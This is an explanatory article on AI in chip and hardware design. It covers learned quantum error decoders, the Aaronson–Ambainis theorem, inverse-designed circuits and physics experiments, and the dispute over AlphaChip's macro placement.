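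*An AI-driven robotic system for two-dimensional hetero-assemblies* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a robot, built by a team led from Shanxi University, that stacks flakes of two-dimensional materials. A vision system finds suitable flakes under a microscope, and the robot aligns them and lowers one onto another with a stamp. As the layers touch, rings of interference in the reflected light show how far the contact has spread, and the robot adjusts the temperature and the stamp. The team improved this control with reinforcement learning on records of earlier runs.

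Global Times reports that the robot made about 100 graphene stacks in roughly 200 hours. The team also attempted 44 transfers at about 1.1 degrees. After screening and fabrication, they cooled and measured 16 devices, nine of which superconducted. That is 56% of the measured devices, but only about 20% of the attempted transfers.

Robots did similar work before researchers used reinforcement learning for it. A University of Tokyo system found about 400 graphene flakes an hour in 2018 and assembled a 29-layer stack. Newer systems learn more of the procedure on their own. Graphene-Info's *New embodied AI system realizes first AI-created graphene and graphene FET* describes Qumus, which started with no experimental data and varied the temperature, contact time, number of rubbing cycles and peeling speed. In five rounds, which took more than four hours in total, it peeled off a flake of 245 square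 micrometres, above its target of 200. It also built a graphene transistor.

Faster sample preparation helps physicists study superconductivity and may eventually help them find materials that superconduct at higher temperatures. Chen Jing, a technology analyst interviewed by Global Times, considers magic-angle graphene far from any application. Chen adds that laboratories around the world still get the high-purity boron nitride crystals for these stacks from a single institute in Japan, so crystal supply remains a bottleneck even with a faster robot.

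### How learned models help build quantum processors

A quantum processor stores data in qubits, each of which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Describing n entangled qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, called amplitudes. Quantum algorithms arrange for the amplitudes of wrong answers to cancel. Many processors use superconducting circuits cooled to around a hundredth of a kelvin. These circuits typically make an error once in every few hundred or few thousand operations. Large calculations may need billions of operations, so engineers encode each logical qubit in many physical ones and correct errors as the calculation runs.

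Reading the qubits to check them for errors would destroy the data, so the processor compares them instead. In the simplest scheme, three physical bits hold copies of one logical bit. One check measures whether bits 1 and 2 differ, and another whether bits 2 and 3 differ. If only the first pair differs, either bit 1 has flipped or bits 2 and 3 both have. With an error rate of 1% per bit, the single flip is 99 times as likely as the double flip, so the decoder treats bit 1 as wrong.

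A real decoder receives the results of hundreds or thousands of such checks over many rounds. Some of these results are wrong, and errors on neighbouring qubits can be correlated. For one logical qubit, the decoder needs to determine whether the errors together have flipped the stored value, but it doesn't have to identify every error.

Google DeepMind's AlphaQubit, introduced in 2024, was an early success for learned decoders. DeepMind trained the neural network on simulated errors and then fine-tuned it on data from Google's Sycamore processor. It made 6% fewer logical errors than a very accurate but slow conventional method, and 30% fewer than a fast one. But AlphaQubit was too slow to use during a calculation. A superconducting processor completes a round of checks in about a microsecond. If the decoder takes two microseconds per round, it is half a second behind after one second, and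 any operation that depends on its output has to wait.

In late 2025, AlphaQubit 2 largely removed this problem for small logical qubits. In the surface code, the standard arrangement of checks on a flat grid, a logical qubit of distance d uses 2d² − 1 physical qubits. Larger distances protect it from more simultaneous errors. AlphaQubit 2 can decode up to distance 11, or 241 physical qubits, in less than a microsecond per round on commercial AI chips.

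Better decoding and more reliable qubits could make a useful quantum computer much smaller. On Google's Willow processor, the logical error rate fell by a factor of about 2.1 each time the code distance rose by two, reaching about 0.14% per round at distance 7. At that pace, an error rate of one in 10 billion would require a distance of 51, or 5,201 physical qubits per logical qubit. If the factor were 4, it would require a distance of 31, or 1,921 physical qubits.

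Reinforcement learning can also keep the qubits calibrated. Every qubit needs control pulses with the right frequency, strength and timing, and the best settings drift. Engineers normally stop the machine to retune it, which would be impractical in a calculation lasting days. In 2025, Google researchers developed a program that instead makes small adjustments to the settings during error correction and keeps those that reduce the number of errors detected. When the researchers deliberately introduced drift, the program made the logical error rate 3.5 times as stable.

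AI can also shorten quantum programs. In most designs, an error-corrected machine performs some operations easily, but one called the T gate requires many extra qubits and much more time. DeepMind's AlphaTensor-Quantum represents the part of a program that needs T gates as a three-dimensional table of zeros and ones. Any way of writing the table as a sum of R simple tables gives a program with R T gates, so the system searches for the sum with the fewest tables. For one type of multiplication, it found a method as efficient as Karatsuba's, a classic method that uses fewer small products than the one taught in school. To multiply 12 by 34, Karatsuba's method uses three products, 1 × 3, 2 × 4 and (1 + 2) × (3 + 4), instead of four.

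### Would quantum processors speed up AI?

Slow data loading and readout make it hard to use quantum processors to train language models, which involves multiplying huge tables of numbers and processing trillions of words. Thirty qubits have about a billion amplitudes, enough in principle to hold a billion numbers. But loading those numbers takes about a billion steps unless the data have a pattern that makes loading easier, however fast the computation that follows. Reading the result is also slow because each measurement of the 30 qubits gives only 30 bits. A quantum memory that loaded many numbers at once would help, but nobody has built one at a useful scale.

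Google researchers have proved that a quantum processor could handle some ordinary datasets with far less memory than a conventional computer. In a polemical blog post, *google just proved quantum computers*, Amit Hagar objects that this would take 60 logical qubits, or hundreds of thousands of physical qubits with current designs. Hagar also points out that the researchers' numerical experiments are simulations run on Google's conventional AI chips.

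Several other proposed speed-ups have disappeared because much of their apparent quantum advantage came from the way the data were stored. In 2016, Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending films that was exponentially faster than any known classical method. It assumed that the data were stored in a form that allowed quick sampling, with larger entries more likely to be picked. In 2018, Ewin Tang showed that a classical algorithm with the same kind of access is only polynomially slower than the quantum one. Researchers soon extended her approach to other machine-learning tasks that rely on a few dominant patterns in the data.

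Other speed-ups are real but small. Grover's algorithm searches N possibilities in roughly √N steps, and theorists have proved that no quantum algorithm can do much better on an unstructured list. Suppose a quantum processor takes 10 microseconds per step and an AI chip checks 10¹⁵ possibilities a second. Both would take about 28 hours to search 10²⁰ possibilities, and the quantum processor would be faster only on larger searches. If each check took a thousand times as long on both machines, the quantum processor would need about three years to catch up.

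### The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem

In November 2026, David Turturean proved a general limit on quantum speed-ups for data without structure. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis, who set out the conjecture in *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups* (2014), had stated it in terms of polynomials. Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, proves this version:

Let p be a polynomial of degree at most d, where d is at least 1, whose value lies between 0 and 1 whenever each of its n variables is 0 or 1. If the variance of p over uniformly random inputs is at least ε, where ε is greater than 0, then some variable i satisfies

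Inf_i(p) ≥ (ε/d)⁷

The influence of the i-th bit, Inf_i(p), is the average of (p(X) − p(Xⁱ))² over random inputs X, where Xⁱ is X with its i-th bit flipped. The theorem implies that every variable can have low influence only if the polynomial has a high degree or a low variance. For example, the average of n bits has degree 1, and each bit has an influence of only 1/n², but the variance is only 1/(4n).

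The theorem applies to quantum computing through queries, the number of times an algorithm looks up a bit of its input. If a quantum algorithm makes T queries, the probability that it answers yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. A classical algorithm can look up the most influential bit, substitute its value and repeat until the remaining polynomial is almost constant. Turturean calculates that this takes at most (4T)⁸ε⁻¹⁴δ⁻⁸ queries to estimate the probability to within ε (here the permitted error, not the variance) on all but a fraction δ of inputs. This bound is polynomial, so an exponential quantum advantage is impossible, but it is high enough to allow large speed-ups. For T = 10 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about 7 × 10³⁴ queries, far more than the number of bits in any real dataset.

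The proof gives every bit a weight at each input, such that flipping any group of bits changes p by at most the sum of their weights. Earlier work had shown that the weights never need to add up to more than a constant times d², however many bits there are. Turturean's main new step shows that a function with such small weights must have an influential bit. Previous general bounds shrank exponentially as the degree grew. Instances of an unreleased Anthropic model found the proof while running in a research system that Turturean built at the company Physical Superintelligence. The proof checker Lean has verified it. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) gives a shorter proof.

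The theorem applies to yes-or-no questions on most inputs. It doesn't affect Shor's factoring algorithm, which finds the period of a repeating sequence, because almost no random sequence repeats. The theorem also doesn't cover search problems, where the answer is a solution instead of a yes or no. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) note in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* that researchers know of a search problem on random data with an exponential quantum advantage. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the theorem rules out speed-ups that most experts hadn't expected to exist.

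The theorem therefore has limited relevance to AI. Neural networks can learn from photographs and text because these are full of structure. A quantum processor would need to exploit some structure that conventional chips can't, and the theorem doesn't establish whether ordinary training data contain any.

Simulating quantum systems is more promising, because the input is only a short description of a material or molecule and the hard part is calculating how it behaves. Spiropulu and Neven (2026), in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, argue that quantum processors could supply accurate training data for AI models of chemistry, especially for the strongly interacting electrons that DFT often describes badly. This is an optimistic view from inside the industry, since Neven leads Google's quantum computing laboratory, but it has some early support. Aaronson (2026), in *Enough with all the world-historic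 milestones*, considers it settled that quantum machines can outperform classical ones on some tasks, though their practical usefulness is still uncertain. In an earlier post, Aaronson notes that some of the best estimates for a standard model of interacting electrons on a two-dimensional grid now appear to come from quantum processors. Results like these could improve the learned models that search for chip materials, even if quantum processors never run a language model.

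## Structures found by search that engineers did not foresee

Besides screening a list for the best candidates, a search can build a structure piece by piece, keeping each change that helps, whether or not the result resembles an engineer's design.

### A circuit evolved on a real chip

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) is an early example, notable because its search ran on real hardware. Thompson used a chip that can be rewired by loading new settings. The search used 100 of its logic cells, controlled by 1,800 bits, which allows about 10⁵⁴² different circuits. The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one, outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this easy by letting the circuit time the input, but Thompson didn't provide one, and each cell reacted in under 5 nanoseconds,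 at least 20,000 times faster than one cycle of either tone.

The program began with 50 random settings. It loaded each one into the chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones, and scored the circuit by the difference in average output voltage between them. To make the next generation, it kept the best circuit unchanged and bred 49 others by combining high scorers and flipping a few bits at random. At five seconds per trial, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

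Thompson's earlier experiments failed because they scored only whether the output counted as a logical 0 or 1. Small improvements did not raise the score, so the search could not select for them.

None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit did it perfectly, using only 32 of the 100 cells. Some of those 32 had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a constant value. He suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Digital designers treat each cell as a switch that is either on or off, but the search did not enforce that rule.

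The circuit worked across the 10-degree range of temperatures it had evolved in, but made errors at 23.5°C and 43°C. The 1996 paper includes no test on a second chip, though people often describe the circuit as one that worked on only one chip. Thompson moved the circuit to another area of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7%, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. He expected trouble on other chips, since no two have exactly the same delays and capacitances. As a remedy, he proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

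### How inverse design works

Thompson's experiment is a form of inverse design, in which the designer specifies the behaviour and a program looks for a structure that produces it. The problem has the same form whether the structure is a circuit, a piece of metal or an optical experiment:

minimise L(R(x), R_target) over every x that someone could build

Here x is a list of numbers describing the structure, such as a grid of pixels with 1 for metal and 0 for insulator. R(x) is the structure's response, R_target is the desired response, and L measures the difference between them. The program starts with some x, predicts or measures R(x), changes x to reduce L, and repeats.

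Chenna and Hashemi, in *Algorithmic Design and Optimization of On-Chip Multilayered Pixelated Passive Networks*, wanted a piece of metal that combines the outputs of two amplifiers over a wide range of frequencies. Their version of the problem is

maximise, over x, the smallest value of |S(f, x)| for f from 20 to 120 gigahertz

where S is the share of the signal's amplitude that gets through at frequency f. Suppose one design lets through 0.65 at most frequencies but only 0.3 at one of them, and another lets through 0.5 everywhere. This score prefers the second. An average would prefer the first.

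The simplest way to choose the next x is to flip a few pixels at random and keep the change if the score improves. Genetic algorithms, like the one that produced the tone circuit, combine parts of good designs.

Gradient descent is faster when it is possible. The program lets each pixel take any value between 0 and 1, calculates how L changes with each one, and adjusts them all slightly to reduce L. Testing 1,000 pixels one at a time would take about 1,000 simulations, but the adjoint method calculates all 1,000 slopes with two. The method needs access to the simulator's internal calculations, which commercial chip-design tools don't usually give, and the shapes that gradient descent produces often break the factory's rules.

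Reinforcement learning, which produces AlphaChip's odd-looking layouts, is another option.

Most of the computing time goes into evaluating R(x). A surrogate model can replace the simulator, just as learned potentials replace DFT for atoms. *Efficient Automatic Design of a 2D TMD FET* (2026) trains a surrogate on 300 simulations of a transistor made from a two-dimensional semiconductor, then uses it to label 30,000 more designs. It trains a second model on those designs to predict a structure from the desired performance, which is harder because several structures can give the same performance. According to *Advancing statistical learning and artificial intelligence in nanophotonics inverse design*, a surrogate can also be reused for new targets, whereas an ordinary search usually starts over.

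### Wireless chips

Besides transistors, a radio chip contains shaped pieces of metal called passives. They filter and combine signals, and help power pass from one circuit to the next without reflecting back. Engineers normally choose a coil or line from a catalogue of known shapes and adjust its dimensions.

Kaushik Sengupta's laboratory at Princeton replaced the catalogue with a grid of metal tiles. In work published in *Nature Communications* in December 2024, the team trained a neural network to predict how any pattern of tiles would respond, then used it to search for new designs. SciTechDaily's *AI's Strange Chip Designs Are Faster, Smarter, and Game-Changing* (2025) reports that the method produces complex structures in minutes, where conventional algorithms may take weeks. The patterns look random, but the team has used them in working broadband amplifiers. An amplifier the laboratory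 designed with deep learning in 2022 kept at least half its maximum output power from 30 to 94 gigahertz.

The system also produces faulty arrangements, including elements that don't work, and Sengupta says there are "pitfalls that still require human designers to correct". *A Survey on the Symbiosis of Artificial Intelligence and Terahertz Networks* (2026) describes later work that adds reinforcement learning to choose the amplifier's overall circuit as well as the shape of its metal.

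At the University of Southern California (USC), Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi search without a surrogate or training data. Their designs use three layers of metal and the vertical connections between them, which gives 13 valid combinations at each position. A grid with 88 independent positions therefore has about 10⁹⁸ possible layouts. For the power combiner, the search began with a simple sheet of metal joining all the terminals. Each round ran full electromagnetic simulations of six variants, each with up to nine pixels flipped. A finished design took 250 to 500 simulations, or 6 to 10 hours.

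The USC news article *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) gives the reason for avoiding machine learning. Chenna calculates that generating enough training data would take several decades. That is plausible for one machine, which would need 25 years to run ten million simulations at about eight minutes per round of six. A thousand such machines would finish in nine days, so the obstacle is the budget rather than the method. Gruet adds that no dataset could be large enough because there are more layouts than atoms in the universe, but a surrogate only has to generalise from a sample. Sengupta says that the possible configurations of a wireless chip also outnumber the atoms in the universe, yet the Princeton surrogate works.

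Tower Semiconductor manufactured the USC designs with a standard process, and measurements of the filters closely matched the simulations. *Topology-Optimized Nonintuitive Multilayered mm-Wave Power Amplifiers* reports fabricated amplifiers with a peak efficiency above 30% in less than 0.08 square millimetres. In another test, the search repeatedly shrank a filter's pixels and then adjusted the design to recover the lost performance, reducing the pixels' width from 10 to 6.5 micrometres in about three days. The final filter took up 58% less area with no loss of performance.

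Hashemi told Gruet that a computer can now design these circuits better than traditional methods. The evidence is stronger for faster design than for better circuits. Chenna and Hashemi compare their power combiners favourably with earlier ones, but they rely on simulations. The filters they measured are competitive with many conventional designs but fall short of the best, although peak performance wasn't the aim.

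AI processors contain little radio circuitry, so inverse design could help them more through optical links. In 2015, engineers at Stanford used inverse design to create a silicon component that separates signals carried by two colours of light. The working device was only 2.8 micrometres across.

### Experiments in physics

Mario Krenn, now at the University of Tübingen, started designing experiments by computer when he was a student in Vienna. His group couldn't find an arrangement of lasers, crystals and mirrors that would produce a certain kind of entanglement. He described the components mathematically, then wrote a search program in a few hours. The program ran overnight and found a solution. By Krenn's count, three lasers, three beam splitters and three detectors allow 1,000 combinations, and five of each allow 81,000, but real experiments use many more parts.

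A later program from his group, PyTheus, represents an experiment as a graph. In the simplest version, each dot is a detector, and each line is a crystal that can send one photon to each of two detectors. For four detectors a, b, c and d to fire together, two crystals must each emit a pair. There are three ways to pair up the detectors, so the amplitude for all four firing is

w(ab)w(cd) + w(ac)w(bd) + w(ad)w(bc)

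where each w is a number describing one crystal's strength and phase. If the first product is 1, the second −1 and the third 0, they cancel and the four detectors never fire together. Adding a property such as polarisation gives one sum like this for each combination of results, and together the sums describe the quantum state. The program starts with a graph containing many possible lines. It adjusts the numbers until the state matches the one wanted.

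Krenn's student Sören Arlt used PyTheus to study entanglement swapping, which entangles two photons that have never interacted. The standard method, from 1993, is to start with two entangled pairs and jointly measure one photon from each. PyTheus returned a simpler arrangement that looked so unfamiliar that Krenn assumed it was wrong. The arrangement relied on interference between several photons, an idea from a separate line of research. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* reports that a team led from Nanjing University built the arrangement in 2024 and that it worked.

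Rana Adhikari, a physicist at Caltech, used software from the same family to look for a better version of LIGO, the pair of detectors that first observed gravitational waves. Each detector sends laser light along two 4-kilometre arms and compares their lengths. The first designs were too complicated for anyone to follow. Even after simplifying the output, the researchers needed months to understand one design, which sends the light around an extra 3-kilometre ring before it reaches the sensor. The ring probably reduces quantum noise by a method that Russian theorists had worked out decades earlier but no one had tested experimentally.

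Adhikari estimates that the design would have made LIGO 10 to 15% more sensitive. Its range would be that much longer in every direction, so it would cover 33 to 52% more space and detect correspondingly more collisions. Unlike the entanglement experiment, this design exists only in simulation.

An international team reviewed the field in *Nature* on 2 September 2026. Techno-Science's *AI now designs unexpected physics experiments* summarises the review, which also covers particle detectors and antennas for detecting neutrinos. In several of the studies, the computer's designs matched or beat those of specialists, and laboratories have built some of them. People still choose the question, the available parts and the measure of success. In Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial supera a científicos en el diseño de experimentos* (2026), Krenn describes the work as an enormous optimisation problem,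 very different from what a chatbot does.

### Devices trained through their own physics

Some researchers have returned to testing on real hardware, this time for devices that process signals or run neural networks. In January 2025, a team led by physicists at the University of Vienna reported a device made from a magnetic film under a square grid of wire loops. Ripples in the film's magnetism carry the signal, and the current in each loop changes how they travel. A program adjusts the currents, measures the output and keeps the changes that improve it, without using a simulation. It configured the same device first as a filter that blocks one narrow band of frequencies, then as a splitter that sends different frequencies to different outputs.

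Neural networks have too many adjustable numbers for trial and error to work well, but gradient descent needs slopes, which a physical object doesn't provide. In 2022 a team at Cornell University got around this by running each example through the real device and using an approximate digital model only to estimate which way to adjust the settings. The model's errors then matter less, because every correction is based on what the device actually did. A metal plate shaken by a loudspeaker was trained to recognise handwritten digits with 87% accuracy, and an optical system reached 97%. The plate's score is poor, since one of the simplest software methods gets about 92%. The experiment shows that the training works on almost any responsive object, but not whether such an object could compete with a chip.

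Mass production would also be difficult. A company can copy a trained neural network onto thousands of identical digital chips, but settings trained on one physical device depend on that device's quirks, as the tone circuit's did. Each copy would probably need some training of its own.

### Unfamiliar uses of known equations

Most of these designs can't be new physics, because a simulator contains only the equations people put into it, but news reports sometimes present them that way. The designs may still be surprising, since nobody can foresee everything that follows from a set of equations.

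| Surprising design | What scored each trial | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tone circuit | The chip itself | Probably coupling between neighbouring cells |
| Pixelated wireless structures | Electromagnetic simulator, or a network trained on simulations | Ordinary circuit elements, in the cases analysed |
| New entanglement swapping | Equations of quantum optics | Interference between several photons |
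| Gravitational-wave detector | Optical simulator | Probably a known theory of noise reduction |

In *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, Zhou and Sengupta (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the layouts of 22 wireless structures as text and asked it to describe each as an equivalent circuit, without using tools. The model traced the connections correctly in every case. For the pixelated layouts, the predicted responses had roughly the right shape, but their features were about 16% too low in frequency. So at least in these single-layer designs, clumps of tiles act like the capacitors, inductors and transmission lines in textbooks.

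Chenna told Gruet that he cannot explain why his multilayer shapes work. He means that nobody can describe them in terms a designer would use. The measured filters closely match the simulations, which is good evidence that Maxwell's equations, the standard laws of electricity and magnetism, fully account for the filters' behavior.

A search can also reach designs that the simulator models incorrectly. In a pixel grid, two metal tiles may touch only at a corner, which breaks the factory's rules and can stop an electromagnetic simulation from reaching an answer. Chenna and Hashemi prevent this by making such tiles overlap slightly. Without such safeguards, a design may score well because of an error in the simulator.

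A physical test, unlike a simulation, includes every effect in the silicon, whether or not anyone has modelled it. The coupling in the tone circuit was almost certainly ordinary electromagnetism that the chip's logic diagram leaves out. In principle, though, a search on real hardware could find an unknown effect, and the clue would be a device that kept outperforming the best simulation of it. Infobae reports that Krenn hopes for something close to a universal simulator of physics, which would greatly widen the range of searches but still confine them to known laws.

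### What unexplained designs cost

The most obvious concern is whether these structures work reliably outside the tested conditions. Chenna and Hashemi argue that their passives tolerate manufacturing errors about as well as conventional ones, because the pixels are several micrometres wide and the errors are tens of nanometres. An error of 50 nanometres changes a 10-micrometre pixel by 0.5%. The same error would destroy a modern transistor, so their argument doesn't apply to smaller structures. They didn't include variations in layer thickness in the search, and a full statistical study would mean measuring thousands of devices or writing a special simulator.

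Designers can make the search more demanding by scoring each structure on its worst result across several temperatures and manufacturing errors. Thompson's plan to use ten chips had the same purpose. Simulating ten conditions can take up to ten times as much computing, which could lengthen a 10-hour search to about four days.

Some components are easier to verify than others. A passive component responds to each frequency independently, so an engineer can measure it across the band and know how it behaves there without understanding why. Testing every input is impractical for digital logic such as an adder for two 64-bit numbers, which has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs and would take about 10²² years to test at a billion inputs per second. Engineers instead use software to prove that the circuit is equivalent to a simpler description. An odd arrangement of gates is acceptable if the proof succeeds,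 but a circuit like the one that evolved in 1996 has no such proof, because it doesn't behave as logic. A ZME Science commentary on the Princeton work points out that faults are also harder to trace when nobody knows what each part is for.

Unreadable layouts can both help and harm security. Chenna and Hashemi regard them as a protection against counterfeiters, who can't disguise a copy without knowing which parts they can safely change. A company could also give each customer a different layout with the same performance to trace leaks. But an inspector who can't explain the tiles would also struggle to notice a harmful feature in the approved layout, and comparing the chip with that layout would reveal only later changes.

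Language models may make some of these designs easier to understand. The University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* describes a model from Krenn's group that generates general rules instead of single experiments. Researchers can read a rule and apply it to new cases. Gragera Garcés (2026) reports in *Meta-design* that some of the resulting constructions were previously unknown.

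Zhou and Sengupta then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to repair seven wireless structures that had missed their targets. It could change up to 12 tiles in each and use five simulations to check its work. All seven improved, and five met the full specification. In one, the model identified a patch of metal as a capacitor plate connected only to ground. Changing two tiles connected the patch to the signal path, and the share of power lost fell from 17% to 10%, close to the 9% the model had predicted. The seven repairs cost $33 in total. The researchers didn't run a random search with the same limits, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from understanding the circuit.

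## AI in processor design

AI helps designers write a processor's RTL and lay out its circuits. Layout comes later in a project, but researchers tackled it first.

### Layout as a game

A block of a processor can contain a few hundred macros, large ready-made components such as memory arrays, and millions of smaller standard cells. The macros' positions largely determine how long the wires are, which affects speed and power use. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) reports that an engineer would place the macros, wait up to 72 hours for EDA tools to evaluate the result, and then try again, often for months.

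Their method, which Google named AlphaChip in 2024, treats the task as a game for one player:

1. The state describes the unfinished layout. It includes the size and type of each component, the connections between components, the macros already in position and the one to place next.
2. An action puts that macro in one cell of a grid of up to 128 by 128. The program rules out cells that are blocked or too full.
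3. The reward comes only at the end. Once the last macro is down, a conventional program spreads out the standard cells and calculates a score.

The score is

R = −(W + λC + γD)

where W is the estimated wire length, C is congestion (how crowded the wiring is) and D is density (how tightly the components are packed). λ and γ set the importance of the last two. A common estimate of a wire's length is half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around everything it connects. For components at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4), the rectangle measures 3 by 4, so the estimate is 7.

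One neural network chooses the moves and another predicts the final score. When a layout scores better than predicted, training makes the moves that led to it more likely. For the main results in 2021, the system first trained on 20 other blocks for 48 hours, then spent up to six hours on each new block using 16 GPUs.

Mirhoseini and colleagues compared their AI method's layouts with engineers' layouts for five blocks of a Google AI chip (TPU). The worst timing violation, the most by which any signal misses its deadline, was smaller in all five. Power was lower in three, and wires were shorter in three. Overall, the AI layouts were about as good as the engineers' and took hours instead of months to produce.

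### The AlphaChip dispute

Since then, people have mostly argued about whether older methods do just as well. One of these, simulated annealing, dates from the 1980s. It makes small random changes to a layout, such as swapping two macros, and keeps every improvement. It also accepts a change that worsens the layout's score by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), which helps it escape from layouts that no single change can improve. As T falls during the run, the chance of accepting a change that worsens the score by 0.005 drops from 37% when T is 0.005 to less than 1% when T is 0.001.

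In 2022 a second team at Google argued that well-tuned annealing beat the new method, but Google declined to publish the work. In March 2023 a group led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, presented a replication based on Google's open-source code, having reverse-engineered some parts. IEEE Spectrum's *Ending an Ugly Chapter in Chip Design* reports that Google's method was competitive but usually not the best. The replication did not include training the method on other blocks beforehand.

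Igor Markov then combined the two evaluations in *The False Dawn* (2023) and concluded that the method lagged behind human designers, annealing and commercial software, and that the 2021 paper had withheld most of the inputs needed to reproduce its results. *Nature* investigated the 2021 paper and reviewed it again. In September 2024 it published an addendum with more detail on the method, and Google released a version of the network already trained on 20 TPU blocks. A peer-reviewed version of Markov's critique, *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, came out that November.

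Google's researchers replied the same month. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, accused the replication of several faults:

- It skipped the practice stage. On one test processor, a network without practice needed 48 hours to approach what a practised one produced in six.
- It used 26 programs to collect experience instead of 512, and half as many GPUs.
- It stopped training too early in at least four cases.
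- Its test chips used 45- and 12-nanometre processes, whereas Google works at 7 nanometres and below.

AlphaChip's developers also pointed out in their reply that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and had co-authored one of the two evaluations. Both sides therefore had a stake in the outcome.

Kahng's group then repeated its experiments to answer these objections. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023; peer-reviewed version late 2025) started from Google's own pretrained network, doubled the recommended training, raised the number of programs collecting training data to 256, and added 7-nanometre designs, including the only test block Google has released.

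Annealing still beat AlphaChip on AlphaChip's own score in six of nine cases and produced shorter wires in seven. AlphaChip had the smaller total timing violation in more than half of the cases. A commercial tool from Cadence produced the shortest wires in eight. For one processor design, AlphaChip needed about 21,500 CPU-hours, counting each GPU as ten CPUs, while annealing needed 900 and the commercial tool fewer than three.

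The results below are for the 7-nanometre design with the most standard cells. Lower is better in every column.

| Layout by | AlphaChip's cost score | Wire (metres) | Power (milliwatts) | Total timing violation (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | 1.06 | 27.2 | 1,402 | 629 |
| Annealing | 1.14 | 26.9 | 1,402 | 941 |
| Commercial tool | 1.54 | 23.3 | 1,343 | 225 |
| Human expert | 1.61 | 24.6 | 1,354 | 193 |

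AlphaChip scored best on its own measure, but the two layouts with the worst scores were the best after commercial software completed the wiring. The score seems to be a large part of the problem. Among 30 good layouts of another processor, Cheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.40 between the score and final wire length, but only 0.05 between the score and the worst timing violation. In a random pair of those layouts, the better-scoring one would have shorter wires about 70% of the time and better worst-case timing about 53% of the time.

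Goldie and colleagues object that the commercial tool is newer than their method and might have copied from their work. But Cheng and colleagues also tested the tool's 2019 version, which predates Google's first paper, and on one design its layout had wires 13% shorter than AlphaChip's. The objection about practice is stronger. On a block with 532 macros, training from scratch failed completely, while the practised network produced a usable layout. Even on that block, annealing produced a better result in 10 hours than AlphaChip did in 189.

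### What use in TPUs settles

Google has continued to use the method. Goldie and colleagues list 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, which went to the factory in October 2022. Another seven are in Axion, a general-purpose processor. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that the Taiwanese chip company MediaTek extended the method for its own chips.

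Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in three generations of chips, which shows that they are good enough to manufacture. A bad layout could delay a project worth billions of dollars. Goldie and colleagues say that it took a long time to win the TPU team's trust, even after AlphaChip was ahead on the usual measures. It seems unlikely that Google would use inferior layouts for three generations to protect a research paper, as some critics have suggested.

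But Google's use of AlphaChip in TPUs doesn't show that it is better than the alternatives. Outsiders would need to see what annealing or a current commercial tool produces for the same blocks. Google ran such a comparison in 2020, when engineers ranked anonymous layouts of 20 TPU blocks. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. This is the strongest evidence in its favour, but the tools' licences prevent Google from publishing the details. Communications of the ACM asked Google for benchmarks of AlphaChip's performance and didn't get any.

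Both sides could be right about their own tests. AlphaChip practised on TPU blocks, and Google's engineers could adjust the score to suit those blocks, so it may well do better on them than on an unfamiliar academic design. There is little public evidence that reinforcement learning beats older placement methods in general. Researchers are still trying to fix the method's weaknesses. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for learning inefficiently from a reward that comes only at the end, and proposes learning the reward from experts' layouts instead.

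Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to automate chip design from end to end. It launched in December 2025 and raised $300 million in early 2026 at a $4 billion valuation. Its announcements described a plan for AI and chips to improve each other, but included no layouts or measurements that could settle the dispute.

Reinforcement learning has had clearer success with smaller circuits, where a program can quickly calculate the real area and delay instead of relying on a rough score. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* describes a system that lays out standard cells overnight on one GPU, a job that used to take eight engineers about ten months. Another system designs adders, which can compute their carries in many orders. Its 64-bit adder takes up 25% less area than one from standard tools. These figures come from Nvidia, but they describe narrow tasks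 that are easy to check.

### Rewriting circuits with a language model

A language model can work on a circuit's design before the circuit is placed on the chip. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, was an early example. It keeps a collection of programs, uses Gemini models to propose changes, and saves the versions that do best on an automatic test. Google tried it on a highly optimised arithmetic circuit in the part of a TPU that multiplies matrices, and it found a way to remove some unnecessary bits.

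Unneeded bits are easy to overlook. The sum of four 8-bit numbers is at most 4 × 255 = 1,020, which fits in 10 bits, so a designer who reserves 16 bits wastes six. Google's engineers confirmed that the change was correct and included it in a forthcoming TPU. DeepMind acknowledged that the software for turning RTL into gates had independently found the same saving, so the finished chip probably gained little. The experiment mainly showed that a language model could make a valid improvement to a production circuit.

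The same basic loop underlies later work:

1. The model reads the RTL for a block and writes an alternative.
2. A checker tries to prove that the two versions behave identically.
3. A synthesis tool turns the new version into standard cells and estimates its area, power and speed.
4. A program scores the result, and the model uses the score and any error messages in its next attempt.

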